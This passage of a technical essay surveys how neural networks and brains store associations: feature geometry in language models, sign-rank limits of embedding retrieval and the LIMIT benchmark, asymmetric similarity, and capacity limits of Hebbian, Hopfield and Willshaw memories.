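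A circular arrangement of the months doesn't show how a model calculates with them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added six and eight with the same mechanism that it uses for ordinary sums, then converted 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round its circle of months. Its features for the sum had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, not 12.

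In other cases, a network uses the arrangement of concepts to perform its task. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to give the compass direction between pairs drawn from 1,000 US cities. No pair appeared twice, so the network couldn't learn a map from how often cities appeared together. It learned one direction in its internal representations for each of the two map coordinates. Keeping only these two directions lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent.

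Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder can represent a concept that forms a curved shape either with a small group of features that together span the whole shape or with many features that each cover one stretch of it. In the second case, a single circle could be split into dozens of features, so the number of features in an autoencoder is an unreliable count of a model's concepts.

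The main result on hierarchies comes from Kiho Park and colleagues' *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that, with a suitable measure of angle, the direction for a general category is perpendicular to the differences among its members. A model can then change "mammal" to "bird" without affecting "animal". The members of a category form the corners of a figure, so three members form a triangle. Prieto and colleagues point out that these figures differ from the regular shapes in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which came from packing unrelated features. Neither the attribute model nor the symmetry theory explains the hierarchical arrangement, and Karkada and Korchinski's team lists it as an open problem.

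### When overlap helps

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, overlap between features was mostly a drawback, but those features usually occurred independently, unlike words in real text. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from a lack of space, from structural interference, which reflects real relations in the data.

Prieto and colleagues studied this with the same kind of network, but trained it on text. Each of their 1.6 million training examples recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia. After compressing and expanding this list, the network's estimate for word *i* was

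ReLU(‖*w_i*‖² *f_i* + Σ (*w_i* · *w_j*) *f_j* + *b_i*),

where *f* is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, *w_i* is the word's direction, and the sum covers all the other words. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Interference can help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose "Beatles" has a signal of only 0.3 and a bias of −0.3, and overlaps by 0.25 with each of "Lennon", "McCartney" and "Harrison". If "Beatles" occurs alone, its estimate is zero. If all four words occur, the estimate rises to 0.75. If only "Lennon" occurs, the total is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If the three surnames occur without "Beatles", the estimate is 0.45, so the network partly reconstructs a word that is absent.

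The trained network behaved much like this. It recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames poorly when each word occurred alone, but explained more than half of their variance in real passages. Context improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles". "December" also helped the network recover "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

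Related words formed clusters when the vector had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 but returned when training penalised large weights. The penalty has this effect because giving every word a full-strength direction requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, one per word, while using only the 200 strongest patterns of co-occurrence requires about 200. One network can use both methods. In a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words well enough to pass the team's threshold, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

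Helpful overlap doesn't let a code represent more independent concepts. Correlated words carry less information than independent ones, so a code can store typical combinations compactly, but it makes more errors on unusual ones. For example, such a code is prone to errors on a passage that names three Beatles without mentioning the band.

Correlated inputs also lead different networks to arrange categories more similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared networks that represented 90 categories in 30 dimensions. For uncorrelated inputs, the cosines between categories in one network had a correlation of 0.17 with those in another. When correlations ran across all the inputs, the figure was 0.80. Uncorrelated categories can be packed in many equally good ways, but correlations make some arrangements better than others.

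### Memorising a graph

The months' circle survived because text is redundant. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model also builds a geometry from facts that can't be predicted from one another. They used a *path-star graph*, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central node. The model learned every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. For 75 per cent of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the last node. They tested it on the same task for the remaining paths.

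There are two ways to store the links. An *associative memory* gives each node an arbitrary vector Φ and keeps the links in a separate matrix *W*, which works as a lookup table. The score for going from *u* to *v* is

Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*),

and it is high only for neighbours. A *geometric memory* has no separate table and uses the similarity of the vectors themselves:

Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*).

Transformers reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. This should be extremely hard to learn with a lookup table, because the model would have to trace a path back one link at a time, up to ten times, before giving its first answer, with no help at the intermediate steps. But the vectors of the first and last nodes on a path had moved close together, although the model had never seen them in the same example. The model can therefore find the first node with one comparison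 instead of up to ten lookups.

The geometry appeared even when the model learned only single links, so the path-finding task didn't cause it. A lack of capacity didn't cause it either, because the same kinds of network could learn small graphs as lookup tables when the team froze the node vectors. On a small graph, the lookup table formed in two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometry, so ease of learning doesn't explain the geometry. For sparse graphs like these, the geometry needs about as much storage as the lookup table, or at best half as much. It therefore makes more relations available without greatly increasing the number of links the network can store.

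A simpler network with no room for a separate lookup table offers a partial explanation. Its training favours the strongest patterns in the table of links. Multiplying the table of links by itself gives the number of two-step routes, and further multiplications give the number of longer routes. A pattern with strength 2 grows to 32 after five steps, while one with strength 1 stays at 1, so the strongest patterns describe long-range structure. Researchers do not yet know why deeper networks replace a working lookup table with this geometry.

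Retrieval from geometric memory is approximate, and closeness can suggest links that don't exist. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their graphs are artificial, and that results on unprompted multi-step reasoning in natural language are mixed. Related concepts also don't always stay close together during training. In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), small models learned combinations of two colours and four shapes. The representations of combinations that shared a colour or shape first became similar, but later in training all eight moved towards being equally far apart.

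*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) extends geometric memory to typed facts. In its model, a person's vector is approximately the sum of vectors for attributes such as birthplace and occupation, and an MLP selects the part needed to answer a question. This handles relations with no common offset. For *N* people and *R* relations, the required number of dimensions is proportional to *R* log *N*. The team trained such a network, froze its MLP and supplied vectors for an entirely new set of facts. The network still answered correctly, so the facts were in the vectors and the MLP had learned only how to select the relevant part. However, the network needs about as many parameters in total as a lookup table, and multi-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?", need far more capacity unless the model writes out the intermediate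 answers.

### How far the likeness to shared ensembles goes

Related concepts overlap more than chance would predict, through shared neurons in brains and high cosines in language models. Cosines can be negative and counts of shared neurons can't, but the counts can still put concepts in the same order of relatedness. Suppose 69 neurons stand for "French", 69 for "Japanese", 20 for "capital" and 20 for "country". Paris then shares 69 neurons with France, 20 with Tokyo and none with Japan. The inner products in the toy embedding gave the same order, at 0.49, −0.49 and −0.90. This scheme requires a separate group of neurons for each side of a distinction. In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) did something similar on a large scale, converting dense embeddings into longer, sparse lists with no negative numbers. The sparse lists predicted brain activity in people listening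 to stories as well as the dense embeddings did.

The same ensembles can express typed relations, since replacing the 20 "country" neurons with the 20 "capital" neurons changes the code for Japan into the code for Tokyo. This works only if neurons stand for reusable properties, so it does not help with arbitrary pairings like those that Ison and colleagues taught their patients. In an embedding, a word can also have a property to any degree. A set of on-or-off neurons can only approximate this by including more or fewer neurons for the property, although real neurons can also vary their firing rates.

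The two differ more clearly in learning speed. The patients typically needed only two trials to learn a pair. Word2vec learned its similarities from billions of words, and even on a tiny graph, a model needed about 50 times as many training steps to learn the geometry as to learn the lookup table. A language model can pick up a new link immediately from its prompt, but this leaves its learned embeddings unchanged and doesn't provide the same long-range structure. When researchers put a path-star graph in the prompt instead of training models on its links, the models failed to find the paths even in tiny graphs.

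## Which sets of associations similarity can express

Suppose a table lists the concepts that go with each cue. A code expresses the table if, for every cue, those concepts score higher than all others. Training can move the vectors of related concepts together, but some tables may have no arrangement of vectors that expresses them, however good the training is. Capacity here means the associations a code can express.

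### When there are too few dimensions

If five concepts are points on a flat sheet, a cue is a direction on the sheet that ranks them by how far they lie in that direction. If no three of the points lie on a line, some four of them form a quadrilateral whose diagonals, AC and BD, cross. Three points on a line cause a similar problem.

No cue can rank both A and C above both B and D. The point where segments AC and BD cross lies between A and C, so its score is at least the lower of their scores. It also lies between B and D, so its score is at most the higher of theirs. Two-dimensional embeddings therefore can't express a table in which every pair of the five concepts belongs to some cue.

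In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) generalize this kind of limit. They study search engines that give each query and each document a vector and rank documents by inner product. Here the query is the cue and the relevant documents are its partners. The table of associations has +1 for each partner and −1 for everything else. The *rank* of a table of scores is the smallest number of dimensions the vectors need for their inner products to produce it. The *sign rank* of the +1/−1 table is the lowest rank of any table of scores with the same pattern of signs.

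Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions a search engine needs is either the sign rank of the table it must represent or one less. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a table the search engine cannot represent.

### The experiment and the LIMIT test

Sign rank is very hard to compute, so Weller and colleagues estimated the limits by experiment. They made a table in which every pair of documents was the answer to one query, then adjusted all the vectors directly, without a language model or any text. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every pair right.

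| Dimensions | Documents at the limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |
| 512 | 500,000 (extrapolated) |
| 1,024 | 4 million (extrapolated) |
| 4,096 | 250 million (extrapolated) |

The last three rows come from a cubic curve fitted to results for 4 to 45 dimensions. Real embedding models should do worse, because they must compute their vectors from text. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent every pair of documents on the web.

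They then built a test in plain language, called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two people match each query. All the matches come from the same 46 people, whose 1,035 possible pairs are just enough to supply the queries. The scores below give the percentage of matching profiles that appeared among the first 2 or the first 100 results:

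| Method | Dimensions | First 2 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Arctic Embed | 1,024 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per text | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | one per word | 85.7 | 93.6 |

BM25 is a decades-old method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Its vectors are a sparse code because they have one entry for each word in the vocabulary and most entries are zero. The task is also easy for a model that can read the profiles and queries together. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with the 46 relevant profiles in its prompt.

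The pattern of matches made a large difference to GritLM's performance. When Weller and colleagues drew the pairs at random from all the profiles, GritLM found 61.8 per cent of the matches in its first 100 results, compared with 10.4 per cent for the standard pattern. BM25 scored above 90 per cent on both. The standard pattern is easy for embeddings to represent geometrically, however, so this gap is not good evidence that geometry caused GritLM's low score.

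### Any *k* items in 2*k* dimensions

Give each item a number *t* and place it on the curve (*t*, *t*², *t*³, …, *t*^2*k*). To pick out *k* items with numbers *t*₁ to *t_k*, use the polynomial

−(*t* − *t*₁)²(*t* − *t*₂)² … (*t* − *t_k*)².

The polynomial is zero at the chosen items and negative everywhere else, so those items rank highest. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus a weighted sum of *t*, *t*² and so on up to *t*²ᵏ. The weights are the cue's vector, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

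For *k* = 2, take seven items numbered 1 to 7 and choose items 2 and 5:

−(*t* − 2)²(*t* − 5)² = 140*t* − 69*t*² + 14*t*³ − *t*⁴ − 100.

The cue's vector is (140, −69, 14, −1). Item 3, for example, has the vector (3, 9, 27, 81), and its inner product with the cue's vector is 420 − 621 + 378 − 81 = 96.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 84 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 84 | 0 |

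The same four dimensions are enough to single out any pair from any number of items. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) credits the underlying shape, the cyclic polytope, to Gale and gives the general rule that *h* dimensions are enough to single out any *h*/2 items, rounding down. With 4,096 dimensions, any 2,048 items can be singled out.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, state the matching lower limit, which is that a table containing every set of *k* items out of at least 3*k* + 1 has a sign rank of exactly 2*k* + 1. The theorem of Weller and colleagues then implies that such a table needs at least 2*k* dimensions, and the curve shows that 2*k* are enough. One more dimension is necessary only if all cues must use the same cut-off score.

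This undermines the experiment's estimates, because the extrapolated limits describe a training method rather than what embeddings can represent. Training failed beyond 10 documents in four dimensions, although four dimensions are enough to make any pair the top two among any number of documents. Requiring all vectors to have length 1 doesn't explain the failure, because the points (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*)/√2 all have length 1 and can also make any pair the top two.

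Bangachev and colleagues confirmed this by changing the training loss. Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, which compares a query's matches with all the other documents at once. With this loss, Bangachev and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions had to grow with the number of documents. When they switched to a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no decision, training succeeded with close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

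LIMIT's table is also easy to express. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five dimensions are enough because each query has only two matches. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) agrees that Weller and colleagues' theory doesn't imply that LIMIT needs a large dimension. Weller and colleagues found in their own experiment that 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents.

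The larger models could use a less contrived solution. LIMIT uses about 1,850 different likes, so a model with 4,096 dimensions could give each like its own perpendicular direction and represent a person as the sum of the directions for their likes. With 48 likes per profile and vectors scaled to length 1, every matching profile would score 1/√48, or about 0.14, and every other profile would score zero. This would work for any assignment of likes to people, including people added later.

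### The price is precision

The curve saves dimensions by putting scores very close together. In the example, items 2 and 5 score 100 and items 3 and 4 score 96. With 50,000 items, the last item's fourth entry is 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10^18, while the gap between a partner and a non-partner can be as small as 1. Computing that gap directly takes about 20 digits of precision, but standard 64-bit numbers hold only about 16, and stored embeddings usually hold fewer.

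The *margin* measures this weakness. If all vectors have length 1, a margin of *m* means that every partner scores at least *m* and every non-partner at most −*m*. For a version of the curve with 2*k* + 1 dimensions and *n* items, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee only a margin of

(2*n*)^(−2*k*) × (2*k*)^(−1/4).

For two partners and 50,000 items this is about 7 × 10^−21, so rounding a vector or slightly changing a text could easily change the results.

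A good margin requires surprisingly few dimensions, though. Bangachev and colleagues prove that with unlimited dimensions, the best margin for all sets of *k* items is about 1/(2√*k*), or 0.05 for 100 partners. Getting within a constant factor of that margin takes a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). With a million concepts and 100 partners per cue, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 920, compared with 200 dimensions for the curve.

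The same expression governs how many active features compressed sensing can recover, and the proofs use tools from that field. If the constant is 1, the limit of about 545 features in 4,096 dimensions also applies to partners. Real tables can be easier to represent because they don't contain every possible set.

Typed associations follow a similar rule if each combination of subject and relation has its own cue. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies the bound to databases of facts. If each question, such as "Which cities are in France?", has at most *c* correct answers, 2*c* + 1 dimensions are enough to rank the correct answers first for every question. The paper leaves open whether training can find such a solution efficiently.

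### Why trained models still fail

Weller and colleagues rejected unfamiliarity with the task as the explanation for the models' failure, although few ordinary texts list 48 unrelated likes. They trained a model on LIMIT-like examples with different likes, and it still found at most 2.8 per cent of the matches in its first 10 results.

S and colleagues got a much better result with a different model and training method. They split LIMIT into training and test parts and trained a small Qwen3 model with 1,024 dimensions. The share of matches found in the first 10 results rose from 1.2 to 39.7 per cent, and all the matches were in the first 50. The last figure is suspicious because, if both parts involve the same 46 people, a model that always returned those 46, whatever the query, would find every match in its first 50 results and 22 per cent in its first 10.

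In another, more convincing experiment, training on queries that each name two likes raised the share of LIMIT's matches found in the model's first two results from less than 1 per cent to 28 per cent. Always returning the same 46 people would give about 4 per cent. Training can therefore teach a dense model some of the task, but far from all of it.

The training that produced this improvement made the model worse at other searches. On MS MARCO, a standard search test, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first 100 results fell from 63 to 38 per cent after training on LIMIT, and to 23 per cent after training on the two-like queries. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, reached 100 per cent on LIMIT after training and lost about one percentage point on MS MARCO.

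S and colleagues also tested whether similarity between likes was causing the errors. In the Qwen3 model, the vectors for "black tea" and "iced tea" were only 33 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.84), so a person who likes one can be mistaken for a person who likes the other. When the researchers replaced the likes with unrelated single-token nouns, the dense model still found only 3 per cent of the matches in its first 10 results. The share that GTE-ModernColBERT found in its first two results rose from 27 to 97 per cent.

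A more general cause is again simultaneous load, because a single vector has to represent all 48 likes at once. The more likes a profile has, the less each one contributes, and the more easily an irrelevant profile can score higher by chance. In a simplified model, S and colleagues find that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of dimensions divided by the number of likes. Search engineers call the effect "drowning in documents" because a larger collection makes such errors more likely.

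*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that, on realistic search tests, dense models also perform far worse than their document vectors would allow. It proves that learning to produce good query vectors can be intractable for a broad class of learning methods, even when such vectors exist. Current models therefore seem to be limited more by whether they can learn an arrangement of vectors and store it precisely than by whether one exists.

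### Ensembles obey the same theorems

The overlap of two ensembles is an inner product, so every result about how many dimensions a table needs also applies to ensembles, with the number of neurons as the dimension. For example, if a table has a sign rank of 10,000, no choice of ensembles from 5,000 neurons can express it by overlap.

At equal width, a dense embedding can express any table that overlap can, since it can use the ensembles' ones and zeros as its own entries. It can also express some tables that overlap can't. The curve needs entries with many digits, and cues with negative entries, whereas a neuron is either in an ensemble or not. Ensembles also face the separate limit on partners, because each has a fixed number of members to share.

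The brain's advantage is partly its width. The region modelled by Gastaldi and colleagues has 10 million neurons, about 2,400 times the number of entries in a 4,096-dimensional embedding. As a rough indication of how much this helps, two associated ensembles share 4.5 per cent of their neurons on their figures and so have a cosine of 0.045, while unrelated ensembles have a cosine of about 0.002.

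Randomly compressing these patterns to 4,096 dimensions would add an error of about 0.016 to each cosine. With a cut-off halfway between the two values, about 85,000 in a million unrelated concepts would look associated. Reducing this to one in a million would take about 50,000 dimensions, which is a 200th of the number of neurons but far more than current embeddings have.

A dense embedding can avoid the problem by making associated concepts more alike. If their cosine is 0.3 instead of 0.045, an error of 0.016 hardly matters. But this also makes the partners of one concept more alike. If there are many of them, their cosines with each other are about 0.09 or more on average. Wide, sparse codes can use weak overlaps to represent associations because random overlaps are weaker still.

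Weller and colleagues likewise attribute BM25's success to the high dimension of its vectors. On LIMIT, however, about 1,850 dimensions would be enough to give each liked item its own direction. BM25 probably benefits more there from giving each word a separate entry without having to learn to do so.

### Associations that break the rules of distance

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgements of similarity don't behave like distances. A distance is the same in both directions, but most of his participants preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Inner products and ensemble overlaps are also symmetric, so they can't express this asymmetry.

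Distances must also obey the *triangle inequality*, which means that if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be very far from C. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica was similar to Cuba, and Cuba to the Soviet Union, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) found the same problem in experiments where people name the first word a cue brings to mind. "Asteroid" is associated with "belt", and "belt" with "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" are hardly associated.

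The angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, although their cosines are not distances. If asteroid and buckle each have a cosine of 0.9 with belt, each is about 26 degrees from it, so asteroid and buckle are at most 52 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.62. If each has a cosine of 0.8 with belt, the minimum falls to 0.28. At about 0.71 or below, the two angles can add up to 90 degrees or more, so asteroid and buckle can be unrelated.

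For ensembles of equal size, the corresponding rule is that if asteroid and buckle each share a fraction *s* of belt's neurons, they must share at least a fraction 2*s* − 1 of their neurons with each other. This rule has no effect until *s* exceeds one half, so at the 4–5 per cent overlap measured in humans, the triangle inequality is no obstacle to an overlap code, although asymmetry is still an obstacle however strong or weak the association.

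In *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) found that word vectors from word2vec and GloVe couldn't reproduce important features of human association data because of these geometric constraints. A topic model, which represents each word by its probabilities under a set of topics, reproduced the asymmetric patterns better.

The topic model's success shows that the fault isn't in the inner product itself. Take two equally common topics, space and clothing, with these invented probabilities:

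| Word | Probability of each topic given the word | Probability of the word given each topic |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | (1, 0) | (0.02, 0) |
| Belt | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Buckle | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) |

Each word has one vector as a cue and another as a response, and the strength of an association from one word to another is the inner product of the first word's cue vector and the second word's response vector. Strengths therefore do not have to be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, "buckle" brings up "belt" with probability 0.1, but "belt" brings up "buckle" with probability 0.025. "Asteroid" also brings up "belt" with probability 0.1, but never brings up "buckle".

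Transformers use this repair in attention, where each token has separate query and key vectors. The theorems on sign rank also allow separate vectors for cues and items, so their favourable limits don't automatically hold for a code that uses the same vector for both.

A simpler way to produce some asymmetry with ensembles is to divide the overlap by the size of the cue's ensemble. If North Korea has 100 neurons, China has 300 and they share 60, the overlap is 60 per cent of North Korea's ensemble but 20 per cent of China's. This is a special case of a formula that Tversky proposed, and S and colleagues use the same measure for sets of likes. However, the method divides all of a cue's scores by the same number, so it can't change which response comes first. It also produces no asymmetry if all ensembles are the same size, as they are in the Assembly Calculus.

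A third repair is to let context select a sense. A language model computes a different vector for "belt" after "asteroid" than after "leather", so the two senses no longer have to share one position. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word Associations and the Distance Properties of Context-Aware Word Embeddings*, found that such vectors violated the triangle inequality, as human associations do. The vectors also produced asymmetries, but these didn't match the human ones.

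In the simulation by Gastaldi and colleagues, activating the concept of a city similarly determined which of a person's companions the network recalled. Concept cells seem to respond almost the same way regardless of context, so in the brain, which companion is recalled may depend on other neurons, or on connections that are stronger in one direction than the other.

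## How many associations the connections can store

If the connections between neurons store the associations, a concept's partners no longer compete for its neurons, and one concept can be linked to another without a link back. The limit now comes from the connections, because each one has to help store many associations.

Capacity here means the stored associations.

### A link as a product of two patterns

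The simplest way to store a link is *Hebbian* learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active. Suppose four input units represent cities and four output units represent sights:

- Paris (1, 1, 0, 0) goes with the Louvre (1, 0, 1, 0)
- Tokyo (0, 0, 1, 1) goes with the Skytree (0, 1, 0, 1)
- Rome (1, 0, 1, 0) goes with the Colosseum (1, 0, 0, 1)

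For each pair, the rule adds 1 to the connection from every active input to every active output. After all three pairs, the weights are:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | From input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To output 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To output 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To output 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Activating Paris adds up the first two columns, which gives (3, 0, 2, 1). With a threshold of 2, outputs 1 and 3 become active, which is the pattern for the Louvre. The 1 at output 4 is interference from Rome, which shares an input unit with Paris. Storing two more pairs is enough to cause an error. If Athens (0, 1, 0, 1) is paired with the Parthenon (0, 1, 1, 0) and Cairo (1, 0, 0, 1) with the Sphinx (1, 1, 0, 0), Paris gives (4, 2, 3, 1), and output 2 reaches the threshold and wrongly becomes active along with the Louvre's two outputs.

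Pairing a pattern with itself by the same rule produces pattern completion, as in the attractor network of Gastaldi and colleagues. Many of the classical limits are for this case, but they are still a rough guide to links between different concepts, because storing a link adds the same kind of product to the weights as storing a pattern.

### The classical limits

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in which every neuron connects to every other and about half are active in each pattern. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2017), a survey of such networks, reports that Hopfield's network can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron with Hebbian weights. A network of 1,000 neurons therefore holds about 140 patterns, each recalled with a few wrong units. If patterns must be recalled without wrong units, but the network may fail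 on some of them, the capacity falls to *N*/(2 ln *N*) for *N* neurons, or about 72 patterns in this example. If every pattern must be recalled perfectly, it falls to 36.

Hebbian weights are easy to learn but store far fewer patterns than the best possible weights, whose capacity Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988. Each neuron is a linear readout that has to be on for some patterns and off for the others. With *N* weights, it can produce almost any random list of yes-or-no answers for up to 2*N* patterns, so the limit is 2 patterns per neuron, about 14 times Hopfield's figure.

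Sparse patterns raise the number much further. Two neurons are both active in a quarter of dense patterns, but at a sparsity of 0.23 per cent they are both active in only about one pattern in 190,000. Storing a new sparse pattern therefore rarely changes the weights that an old one needs. Misha Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman showed in 1988 that the limit for sparse patterns is about

1/(2γ|ln γ|)

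patterns per neuron. For γ = 0.0023 this is about 36, and a more exact version of the formula in the survey gives 31.

Both figures are probably too high for a real network, because they assume an extremely large one with extremely sparse patterns. Gritsenko and colleagues warn that capacity approaches the limit slowly. In one analysis, the network reached only 60 per cent of the theoretical value even when one neuron in 100 million was active.

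The neurons in a brain are also not all connected to each other. If all 10 million neurons in the region modelled by Gastaldi and colleagues were, the region could store 310 million patterns, at 31 per neuron. But the limit depends on the number of connections each neuron receives. If each received 10,000, the region could store about 310,000 patterns, however many neurons it had.

A still simpler memory, which David Willshaw and colleagues proposed in 1969, has synapses that are only on or off. Storing a pair turns on every synapse from an active input to an active output, and nothing turns it off again. With *N* units on each side and *w* active, half the synapses are on after about

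0.69 × *N*²/*w*²

pairs, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. An output unit that should stay silent becomes active by mistake only if all *w* of its synapses from the cue are on, which has a chance of (1/2)^*w*. Choosing *w* = log₂ *N* keeps such errors to about one per recall. Specifying which *w* outputs belong to a pair takes roughly *w* log₂ *N* bits, which is *w*² for this choice. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives 0.69*N*² bits, or 0.69 bits per synapse.

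At realistic sizes, the memory stores fewer bits per synapse. With 1,000 units on each side and 10 of them active, it holds about 6,900 pairs of 78 bits each, or 0.54 bits per synapse before allowing for errors. With 500 active on each side, half the synapses would be on after three pairs.

### More memories with less in each

The number of patterns is only half of the comparison, because a sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one. At a sparsity of 0.23 per cent, a random pattern carries about 0.023 bits per neuron, compared with 1 bit for a dense pattern. Multiplying by the number of patterns per neuron gives the bits stored per connection:

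| Patterns | Weights | Patterns per neuron | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Hebbian | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Dense | best possible | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse (0.23 per cent) | Hebbian or best possible | 31 | 0.72 |

With the best possible weights, the sparse network stores about 15 times as many patterns as the dense one but only about a third as many bits. Sparseness therefore lets a network store more memories by making each one smaller, without increasing the total information it can hold. That may be just what a brain needs to remember many separate events and links.

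With Hebbian weights, though, sparse patterns do better on both measures. They store about five times as many bits per connection as dense patterns, because the Hebbian rule leaves most of a dense network's capacity unused but almost none of a very sparse one's. This matters for the brain because a synapse can follow the Hebbian rule using only the activity of the two neurons it joins, whereas finding the best weights for dense patterns requires a more elaborate procedure.

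The table shows how much information the weights hold when the stored patterns are only just stable, but a useful memory must also restore damaged patterns. When restoration is required, the survey puts the limit for a Hebbian network at about 0.09 bits per connection for dense patterns. For sparse patterns, the limit is 0.18 bits when half the active units are missing from the cue, although simulations reached only 0.09. A network storing sparse patterns therefore holds at most twice as much information per connection, and may hold no more in practice, but it can still store many more patterns.

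Rolls and Treves show that even this second advantage depends on the neurons and the learning rule. Suppose each output neuron responds in proportion to its input, with no threshold, and learns by the plain Hebbian rule. Because firing rates can't be negative, two patterns avoid interfering only if they share no active neurons. The limit is 1/γ patterns, the number of ensembles that fit without sharing neurons, which is 434 at 0.23 per cent. If the rule also weakens connections from neurons that are firing below their average, the patterns can cancel each other's interference. The network can then store up to *N* associations, and sparseness gives no benefit.

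A threshold removes small amounts of interference, so the number of patterns that the plain Hebbian rule can store grows roughly as 1/γ², which is about 190,000 when γ is 0.23 per cent. With the weakening rule, capacity grows with the number of inputs, and can greatly exceed that number if both the inputs and the outputs are sparse. Real neurons have thresholds, so sparseness probably helps the brain store more associations. Rolls and Treves add that the total retrievable information may depend on sparseness in a very different way, as the table above illustrates.

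A single network can store memories at more than one level of sparseness. In *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, Kang and Toyoizumi (2023) stored every memory twice in the same weights, once as a sparse pattern unrelated to the others and once as a dense pattern resembling other examples of the same concept. A high activity threshold retrieved the sparse version and a low one the dense version. As the network stored more examples, the dense versions merged and the network retrieved their shared concept, which had not been stored directly. The sparse versions stayed separate for much longer. Within a certain range, the network could therefore recall both a particular example and its concept, and switch between them.

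In an ordinary sparse network, making the patterns sparser always raises the number of memories it can store. In the network that combines sparse and dense patterns, the number peaked at an intermediate sparsity, because the dense patterns easily overwhelm very sparse ones. The design is based on two pathways into the hippocampal region CA3, one with sparser activity than the other. But it doesn't closely match the human recordings, because each of its concepts activates half of all neurons, while real concept cells are highly selective.

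### Facts in a transformer's weights

A language model's weight matrix can store links in the same way. Each fact has a *key*, the vector for the question, and a *value*, the vector for the answer, and the matrix is the sum of their products:

*W* = Σ *v_i* *k_i*ᵀ

To answer question *x*, the model multiplies *W* by the key *k_x* and picks the answer whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. The score of answer *y* is

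Σ (*v_y* · *v_i*)(*k_i* · *k_x*),

summed over all stored facts. If the vectors are random and have length 1, the right answer gets 1 from its own term. Every other fact adds a product of two accidental cosines, each about 1/√*d*, so it contributes about 1/*d* with a random sign. For *N* facts, this interference adds up to about √*N*/*d*. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 facts it is 0.08, and the strongest of the 100,000 wrong answers scores about 0.37, still well below 1.

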